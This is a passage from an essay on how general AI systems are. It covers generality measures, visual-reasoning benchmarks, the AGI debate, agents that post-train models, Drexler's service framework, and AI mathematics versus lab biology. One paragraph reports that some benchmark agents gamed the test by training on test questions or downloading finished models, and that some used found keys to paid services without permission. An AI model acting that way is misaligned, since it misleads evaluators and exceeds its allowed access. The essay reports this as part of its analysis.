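Suppose an office has bookkeeping tasks spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10, and at every level half are payroll tasks and half are tax tasks. One program solves every task up to a difficulty of 5. Another solves every payroll task but no tax tasks. A third solves every task harder than 5 and no others. All three solve half the tasks and have the same capability.

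| Tasks solved | Capability | Average difficulty of solved tasks | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks up to 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| All payroll, no tax | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only tasks above 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

An average score does not show these differences, which matter to an employer. She can tell whether the first program can do a task just by judging how hard the task is. For the second program, she also has to know what kind of task it is, and she may not know in advance which kinds the program cannot handle.

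The researchers tried the measure on people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and several programs had to continue or complete series of letters. The people's normalised generality averaged 0.45. Two programs designed to find regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series, but were less general than most of the people because they missed simpler series with other patterns. In a maze test with 496 people, no single factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. So a person can be general by this measure even if the group has no strong general factor.

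However, the result depends on the scale of difficulty. For the letter series, the researchers measured complexity based on the programs that could generate each series. Nobody has a comparable scale for all intellectual tasks. One could instead call a task easy if most people can do it, but then a machine whose strengths and weaknesses differ from people's will look less general, even if its abilities would form an orderly pattern on another scale.

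### Parked cars and a hidden label

Current models fail at many things that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about images and silent video clips. One question asks whether a car would fit between two parked cars, and another asks why someone in a clip stops running after a bus. In a third, the label on a beaker is hidden, but the labels on its neighbours follow an arithmetic progression. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that required specialist knowledge and those that required only good eyesight.

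Twenty people answered 93.1 per cent of the questions correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 per cent, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6. Astra scored only 6.6 per cent when it answered without seeing the images and clips, so guessing from the wording contributed little to its score.

The human score partly reflects how Guo and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only 15 per cent of the 3,466 that their writers had produced, and dropped some because reviewers disagreed about the answer, so people were bound to do well on the rest. The test therefore shows that people are far ahead of the best models on some tasks, but not how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

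Guo and colleagues also classified 8,573 wrong answers. They attributed 53 per cent to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction someone was facing, and 41 per cent to "latent inference", or working out something the image does not show, such as a motive. Only 5 per cent came from faulty reasoning about facts that the model had got right. The line between the first two categories is blurred, because the most common single error, missing the decisive clue, counts as latent inference but may be a failure of perception.

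The models also had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 per cent and Astra 22 on questions about whether someone or something could physically reach a place, but Astra led by 60 per cent to 40 on questions about hidden things. If one general ability explained all the scores, the same model should lead on both. Each kind of question has only a few dozen examples on average, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of 37 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

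Software can make up for some of these weaknesses. Guo and colleagues ran models on 388 of the questions inside coding tools that let them inspect an image repeatedly. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent, and the best combination, Astra with OpenAI's Codex, reached 59.3 per cent. Looking again helped models find clues they had missed, but it did not help them judge depth. They mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects that line up in space 101 times, compared with 102 before.

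Astra learned to play 55 unfamiliar video games almost perfectly, so its abilities are very uneven when judged by what people find easy. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* tests what models can already do. It gives little evidence of how quickly they could learn to do better, because nobody gave them practice or corrected their mistakes.

### Are current models already general?

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from the common idea that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They say that any exact threshold is arbitrary, and that we judge other people's intelligence only by what they say and do. By that standard, they think the leading models provide more evidence of general intelligence than we require of any individual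 person. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case and prints replies from philosophers.

Chen and colleagues could give a reasonable answer to the results on pictures. They already reject the objection that models have no bodies, pointing out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Similarly, a blind person would fail almost every question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. If someone described the scene to her, she could probably explain why the person stopped running. Giving models written descriptions instead of pictures would show how far they share this ability, though a description might have to leave out the details that make a question difficult.

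Daniel Story objects that the comment changes its standard, first defining general intelligence by what humans can do and then calling it an "anthropocentric bias" to require tasks that involve controlling a body. Will Conner finds it plausible that a general intelligence must also carry knowledge from one domain to another and form its own goals. Chen and colleagues compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. The comparison is a fair reply about goals, at least for Klotz's argument, since an accountant who works only on what her manager assigns can still be given almost any task, but it doesn't address whether models can carry knowledge between domains.

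Tim Maudlin raises a more fundamental objection, that good answers alone cannot prove intelligence because intelligence depends on how a system produces them. A large enough table could list a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and it would pass any written test without being intelligent. It would still be as useful to an employer as a general intelligence, because it would contain suitable replies even to conversations in which someone teaches it a new task. But the table would not fit in the observable universe. A real model has to answer new questions with far less storage, so it must rely on patterns that apply to many questions. These may be a few broad patterns or a great many narrow ones.

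The comment's weakest reply, as far as premise 1 is concerned, is to the objection that models need vastly more examples to learn than children do. Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but the second acquired that skill more efficiently. The comment is therefore better evidence that current models have a wide range of skills than that they have Klotz's meta-capability.

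Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think researchers should stop asking whether models are intelligent. "Intelligence is not what enables generality", they write. They define generality as a system's average performance over all the tasks it will face, and see no need to assume a hidden property that explains this performance. As evidence, they note that models' results on the first two versions of ARC-AGI do not match their results on LMArena, which ranks models by the answers people prefer. This is weak evidence, since people may prefer an answer because of its tone or layout.

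Their main illustration involves three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it learns to play them all. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence", but no single set of abilities meets the sports' conflicting demands. The first engineer therefore achieves generality without assuming that athletic intelligence exists.

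The example, like the office software, shows that breadth need not come from one capacity. But the first engineer knew that the robot would have to play polo. If the owner takes up croquet, the robot's record in the other three sports helps predict how well it will play only if something it learned in them is useful in croquet. Dhar and colleagues rely on such connections when they cite research on training a system for several tasks together, in which it learns structure that the tasks share. They do not need to call this structure intelligence, but it accounts for much of what Klotz attributes to a meta-capability.

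They also recommend measuring generality by how a system's successes are distributed over difficulty, but their formula, unlike the 2021 one, measures how widely the solved tasks vary in difficulty. By this formula, a program that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has a spread of 0.8. One that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has a spread of 2.3, so it counts as less general even though it can do everything the first can and more. The 2021 formula treats both as perfectly general.

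A model may do well on many different tests because it has one general capacity or because it has many separate skills. The difference matters mainly for tasks that nobody has trained the model on, such as applying the tax rules of a country where a firm has just opened a branch. The model's existing scores are a good predictor of its performance on such a task only if the skills behind them also help it learn the new rules, and correlations between test scores cannot show whether they do.

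## AI agents that build new AI capabilities

A model that makes mistakes when it applies an unfamiliar country's tax rules may still be able to write a program that applies them correctly every time. People often get around their own limits in this way. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes 100 small multiplications and many additions, so hardly anyone can do it quickly, but someone who understands the method can build a calculator that does it instantly. Similarly, the engineers who built AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go, could not have beaten him themselves.

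Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes "direct reach" from "indirect reach". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for a reading group, Bostrom considers three kinds of superintelligence: one that thinks much faster than people, one that consists of many smaller intellects working together, and one that can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Their direct reach differs because each is especially good at different tasks, but their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually build the other two. In these terms, multiplying ten-digit numbers quickly is outside the calculator-builder's direct reach but within her indirect reach.

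Premise 4, that almost all intellectual tasks lie within an AGI's reach, could still be true because of indirect reach. Suppose the machine that learns languages and board games easily, but makes no progress in geometry or in judging whether a client is lying, can also write software. It could build a program that searches for geometry proofs, since a computer can check every step of a proof. The machine could then supply the proofs without learning geometry. A system whose only skill was building other AI systems might cover a very wide range of tasks this way.

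A system that detects when clients are lying would be harder to build, because the machine would need recordings of many clients who are known to have lied or told the truth, and few firms have any. Indirect reach therefore still depends on premise 5, that the means of learning are available, because the new system needs data, feedback and computation too. The builder must also be skilled enough to make the system, and somebody must be able to tell whether it works. For example, the woman with the calculator can check it against a few multiplications she has done by hand.

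Bostrom's "eventually" also makes indirect reach a weak notion unless one adds a time limit. If people can build a superintelligence at all, everything it could do is already within their indirect reach. Klotz's argument depends on how well AI systems can build new capabilities within a time that somebody would be willing to wait.

### Training a model in ten hours

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. They first train it on a huge amount of text, which produces a base model that only continues whatever text it receives. Then, in post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training without human help. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run programs, edit files and search the web over many steps.

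Each agent received a small base model, a test on which to improve the model's score, and ten hours' use of one H100, a processor designed for AI. Four base models and seven tests, on subjects from school arithmetic to health advice, made 28 combinations. The agents got no training data or starter code, and could use any method as long as they did not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another language model checked for cheating, and any run it flagged got the base model's score.

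In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a base model from Google better at writing short Python programs. It gathered about 200,000 examples and started training, but the job timed out after nearly six hours, 38 per cent of the way through. With four hours left, Claude cut the number of examples to 20,000 and trained the model again. It then repaired an error in the model's files and did a last round of training on 30,000 examples. The base model solved none of the test problems at the start and 37 per cent at the end. Running Claude cost $4.62.

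The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. The official versions of the same models, post-trained by their developers, averaged 51.1 per cent. These averages give more weight to tests on which official post-training improves scores least.

Much of the agents' improvement may have come from showing the models what kind of answer to give. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the base models' input, without any training, the average score rose to 18.1 per cent. The agents' main advantage over this method was on a test of function calling, in which a model must write an instruction to another program in exactly the right form. The models that Opus 4.6 trained scored 75.9 per cent on it, and the untrained models with examples scored 1.7 per cent. On the other six tests, weighted as in the overall average, Opus 4.6's models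 averaged about 18.9 per cent and the untrained ones about 19.4 per cent.

Later agents did much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| School arithmetic | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
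| Programming | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Function calling | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

The base model averaged 4.5 per cent, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79 per cent of the gap between the base model and the official model. In March, the best agent had closed 36 per cent. The March figure is an average over all four base models, so the two are only roughly comparable, but the improvement is so large that the choice of base model probably doesn't explain all of it.

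The comparison with the official models is unfair to both sides. The companies had expert teams and thousands of hours of processor time, but they were making one model for all seven subjects, conversation and much else, while the agents trained a separate model for each test. An agent that does well on all seven tests has therefore produced seven specialized models, much as AlphaZero produced three.

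Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading finished models instead of training their own, or finding keys to paid services and using them without permission to generate training data. This raises a model's score without giving it the skill being tested. If an AGI is to handle a task by building a system for it, the AGI or somebody else must be able to tell whether the system has the skill or only scores well on the test. This will be hardest for tasks that nobody involved can do.

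Training can improve the ability to build capabilities, as it did when a machine discovered learning rules for Atari games. Most attempts to raise scores on PostTrainBench have changed the harness, for example by giving agents explicit procedures for planning, preparing data and checking results. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead describes a way to produce many practice tasks, which developers can use to train a model to be better at post-training other models.

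### Agents at work in OpenAI

Post-training for a known test is a small part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a much wider range of its researchers' work. It reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

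Success rates varied greatly by kind of task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when asked to monitor training runs, but only 35 per cent when asked to launch one and 25 per cent when asked to write inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69 per cent for communication, 58 for analysis and 43 for building research infrastructure. It also mentions that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

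OpenAI estimated these success rates itself from the work its researchers gave to agents, so the tasks were not the same from month to month. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the rise. Suppose that success rates stay at 79 per cent for monitoring tasks and 25 per cent for serving-code tasks, and that researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring grows from 10 to 39 per cent of the tasks, the overall rate will rise from 30 to 46 per cent even though the agents have not improved. The overall rate could also understate improvement, since researchers may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents.

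An agent that succeeds half the time may save little work if somebody has to check everything it does. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, therefore looks at how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80 per cent. He puts the limit at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure has already been adjusted upwards to allow for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating from scores on standard tests would give a limit 33 times as long.

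The company and its critics may both be right about the trend, because models' abilities can grow quickly and still be much weaker in ordinary work, where instructions are vague and software breaks, than test scores suggest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reaches the conclusion in its title but adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

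People also still had most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher credited Codex with key insights while they worked together, and another said he had the main idea but it only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Earlier in the year, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents did more and more technical work but rarely did any high-level planning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the faster improvement of its base models in 2026 mainly to long-term research and spending on computation, and only partly to automation.

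### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform when they have to decide for themselves what to try. The agents were given the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public, so they could not look up the findings. The people who had spent months on each question could judge the agents' work. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, processors for its experiments and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

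The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed much the same lines of research as the authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and dismissed the ideas when the results were negative. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

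The agents also had plenty of warning. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from other AI systems, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of revisions. The human authors later made many of the same criticisms. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats to their existing findings.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. No human researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days, so a person might also have failed under those conditions. But a shortage of time or money cannot fully explain the agents' failures, because both stopped with hours left and over half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all the same problems appeared. They have not yet published results for later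 models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

In PostTrainBench, the agents knew exactly which score to raise and could measure their progress after every attempt, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as an answer and recognise that they did not yet have one. A calculator is easy to build in this respect, because everyone agrees on the right answer to a multiplication. Someone building a system for settling disputes with clients must first work out what a good settlement is.

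### A workshop instead of a worker

Drexler, who distinguishes learning from competence, thinks AI development as a whole could be organised so that the system that builds a tool need not be the one that uses it. His proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence*, "comprehensive AI services", would cover nearly all intellectual tasks without a general agent. Olivia Lee's *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A tax program and a machine translator are both services in this sense.

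Suppose the accountant's firm opens a branch in Chile. One AI service collects the Chilean tax rules, another writes a program that follows them, and another tests the program on past returns. People at the firm decide whether the results are good enough. The finished program only prepares Chilean returns. If the firm later needs a program to translate its Chilean contracts, it can build one with many of the same services. AlphaZero already worked a little like this, but engineers had to describe each new game to it. Drexler wants to automate the engineers' work as well.

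Drexler (2019) argues in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides, that research and development is a collection of tasks, such as choosing a design, training a system, testing it and improving it after users complain. AI services could therefore take over more and more of the work of developing new services, including better development services. AI technology would then improve itself without any single system modifying its own program. Drexler concludes that "Automated service development is general intelligence".

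### Rare tasks, large projects and mixed subjects

One problem is the cost of developing a separate system for each task. If the firm files one Chilean return a year, having a person or a general system read the rules may be cheaper. Drexler replies that developers can pool experience from every copy of a service and divide the cost among all its users. For example, a company can train its self-driving software on the journeys of every car it has sold, while a human driver learns only from her own.

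This is a good reply for tasks that many people share. Thousands of firms file Chilean tax returns, so each would pay only a small part of the cost. It is less convincing for tasks that only one customer needs done, such as following the file-naming habits of one branch. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 for all 28 models, or about $25 each, and ten hours on the processor cost up to $30. This suggests a price of under $60 for a small specialist, which many firms could afford for a task they do every week. But in PostTrainBench somebody had already written the test, and most of the resulting models were worse than the official ones. For a task that comes up once, it makes more sense to give a language model the relevant documents and let it learn from its input.

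In a large project, somebody also has to divide the work, choose a service for each part and notice when the parts don't fit together. If a single AI system does all this for any project, it begins to look like the general agent that Drexler considers unnecessary. He replies that even high-level design work breaks down into distinct subtasks, none of which requires such an agent. An AGI would need to perform the same functions, and the services would only organise them differently. He also expects people to keep the strategic decisions, since competition gives them little reason to hand them to machines, and he regards human supervision as valuable in itself.

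The evidence from AI research partly supports him. OpenAI's researchers delegate many separate tasks and keep most of the planning. But if people do the planning because agents are bad at it, then the services cover the tasks only in combination with people. Some work is also hard to divide in advance. A shopkeeper trying to make a profit cannot list at the start of the year all the problems she will have to solve, so a set of services could advise her but not replace her.

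Many tasks also belong to several domains. A dispute over a Chilean contract may involve law, accounting and two languages, and specialists who each see only their own part may miss that the case depends on how one sentence is translated. Drexler replies that limiting a service's task does not require limiting its knowledge. A translation service may know a lot about law and medicine, which will improve its translations of contracts and prescriptions, and still only translate. Developers can likewise train specialised modules on overlapping subjects.

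This solves the problem, but it makes the services much less narrow than they first appeared. A translator that has learned enough law to understand a contract could probably learn to draft one with little further training. Developers have since built much broader systems. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, a month after Drexler's report, and such models now do translation, programming and much else. The agents in PostTrainBench were all general-purpose language models in a harness, although the products they built were specialists, as Drexler expected and as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

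### One key or many

Even if Drexler is right that for almost every intellectual task there could be a system that does it, it does not follow that a single system could do almost all of them, just as every lock having a key does not mean that one key opens every lock. Klotz's conclusion is about one machine, so to derive it from Drexler's premise, one has to say which part of the arrangement is the AGI.

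The AGI could be the whole collection of services, including those that develop new services, as the slogan in Drexler's slides suggests. The collection would then be applicable to almost anything, and an employer might not care that no single program in it was. But "an AGI" would mean something more like an industry. If people still chose the tasks and judged the results, the capacity attributed to the machines in premise 3 would partly belong to those people.

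The AGI could instead build the specialised systems and use them as tools. This is closer to Klotz's argument, since we already count the tax program as part of what the accountant can do. The AGI would be able to do a task if it could build a suitable system, tell whether that system worked, and use it when appropriate. Current agents can often build a suitable system when they have a score to aim at. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that agents are much worse at judging their own work when they have no such score.

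On either reading, some capacity to acquire other capacities is still necessary. A fixed collection of services covers only the tasks that someone has foreseen, and the firm will eventually open a branch in a country for which no tax program exists. Under Drexler's proposal, this capacity can be spread over many systems, and the finished program need not learn anything, but some part of the system as a whole must still be able to work out how to do the new task.

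## Mathematics and laboratory biology compared

The agents that trained other models did best when they had a score to aim at. Mathematics offers better feedback than a score, because a computer can check every step of a proof. A mathematician who doubts a step can often settle the matter at her desk. Laboratory biology offers little feedback until someone has done an experiment. To find out whether a drug damages the liver, for example, a biologist must give it to animals, then to people, and wait for the results. Both fields are clearly intellectual, so comparing them is a good test of premise 5, that the means of learning are available.

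### From school arithmetic to open problems

In 2021, a model that OpenAI had trained on school arithmetic scored 55 per cent on a test where children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent, according to Mint. By 2025, models were being tested on research-level problems, such as those in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best model solved about 5 per cent of the Tier 4 problems when the set appeared in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

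The two figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* replaced the original 50 problems with 43 in June 2026, in an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But these errors cannot explain much of the rise. Even if half of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent on the full set would have been only 10 per cent on the others.

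Somebody already knew the answers to those problems, but on 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced an unreleased model's results on open problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each containing a result and its consequences or alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports. One manuscript claimed to settle the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science. Two months earlier, when the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz suggested that AI might solve it one day, a colleague thought she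 was joking.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9 per cent of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The failures would show what kinds of problem the model cannot solve. But a 9 per cent success rate is not a great handicap when an attempt takes a few hours and thousands of attempts can run at once. One laboratory team that spent a month on each of 4,000 hypotheses would need 333 years.

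### What a computer can check

Attempts that take little effort are useful only if someone can pick out the successes. Mathematicians increasingly do this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small piece of code, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

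The table shows how far the checking of the main claims had got, according to the latest reports.

| Claim | Date (2026) | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | September | Lean accepts a proof, but it differs from the one in the paper |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | October | Lean proofs exist for about 42% of the main results |
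| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | October | OpenAI has published the model's output for experts to study |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | October | OpenAI has published the model's output for experts to study |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics | October | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Lean and other checkers accept the proof |

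The manuscripts without Lean proofs are less reliable. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain serious errors.

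A proof that Lean accepts may still prove the wrong statement. If someone defined a prime as any odd number, Lean would accept a proof that 9 is prime. So a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. In the Navier–Stokes case, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean code does not correspond to its paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

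A proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed a much stricter check. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of about 17 million lines that he had produced with Claude. He did not have to write the formal statement of the hypothesis himself, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described one for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

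Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Sutherland found that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled and that its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Two other checkers accepted the proof. The verified result includes a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis, for a family of related functions. The proof could be wrong only if all these programs failed to detect the same mistake.

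International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said nobody yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to study. The checks do not cover Anthropic's other claims from November, which include a stronger Navier–Stokes result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster and a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different.

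### General ability or practice at mathematics?

Mathematics was unusually easy to teach to machines. As Mint points out, companies could train models on problems with right and wrong answers, so the models got reliable feedback on every attempt. Some of the ability behind these results may therefore be useful only where developers can train models in the same way. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers a world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

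OpenAI has long described its approach as general. In July 2025, one of its experimental models reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that the company called it a general-purpose reasoning model, and that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train an agent and a model for programming contests. But a general training method can produce narrow systems, as AlphaZero's did. The October results are better evidence of how general a single system can be, because one model worked on number theory, geometry, algebra and mathematical physics, and it could not have memorised solutions that nobody had found.

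It may still have relied heavily on the published literature. After OpenAI announced ten results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. This matters for deciding who gets credit, but it matters less for Klotz's argument, since people also acquire skills by building on what others have written.

The Riemann proof also depended on a person. Alpöge says that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and directed Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his account, in which Claude then "far outpaced" him. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had found a partial result while trying. Alpöge's timeline of the later work covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI result of 6 October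 to 16 November. Claude's success may have come from a better model, Alpöge's direction, OpenAI's new ideas or all three. Nobody can tell how much each contributed without repeating the work with one of them missing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". That would include much of programming and AI research, but not tasks whose results are hard to judge or take years to test. A few days after the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz wrote that AIs were still "remarkably bad" at writing, although one person he quotes thought Google's newest model was great at it. A kernel cannot check the quality of a short story as it can check a proof. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence of what models can learn from plentiful and certain feedback, but weak evidence of what they can learn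 without it.

### Four years of work on an enzyme system

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and a model may predict from the enzyme's sequence which reaction that is. To check the prediction, somebody has to make the enzyme, mix it with the right chemicals and measure what happens.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic said only that Claude had "helped".

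If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude started with findings that people had spent years obtaining, as well as the sequences in public databases. To work out Claude's contribution, one would need to know what the group told it and which of its conclusions the group had not already reached. Even an inference that was entirely Claude's would rest on measurements people had made, and people would have to make more measurements to confirm it. The case is therefore some evidence that a model can reason usefully about biological data, but it does not show that a model can do without a laboratory.

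There was a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Whoever deserves the credit, anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the Lean code, whereas someone who doubts a claim about an enzyme has to repeat the experiments.

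### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests thinking about this difference in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence" on a task. These are high if a cleverer worker would do the task much better or faster, and low if something else limits the work. The idea comes from economics, where the marginal return to labour or land is the extra output a business gets from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots.

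He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Physical processes take time, since cells and animals must grow and some experiments cannot start until others have finished. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but few new measurements to test them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. People impose limits through laws, habits and the need for consent. The laws of physics also constrain any AI, however intelligent.

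Most of these limits matter little to pure mathematics, although the hash example showed that some computable tasks are beyond any mind. They matter a great deal to biology. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which the researchers spend 10 thinking and 90 waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks instantly saves the 10 days and no more. The work then goes 100/90, or 1.11, times as fast, a gain of 11 per cent. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and a machine does it *s* times as fast:

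speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). If thinking takes up 99 per cent of the time, as it might in mathematics, the limit is 100 instead of 1.11.

But this calculation assumes that a cleverer researcher would do the same experiments. She might see that half of them were unnecessary, or find a method that gives an answer in half the time. The table adds these changes to the example one at a time.

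| | Thinking (days) | Experiments (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 90 | 1.1 |
| Also half as many experiments | 0 | 45 | 2.2 |
| Also experiments that take half as long | 0 | 22.5 | 4.4 |

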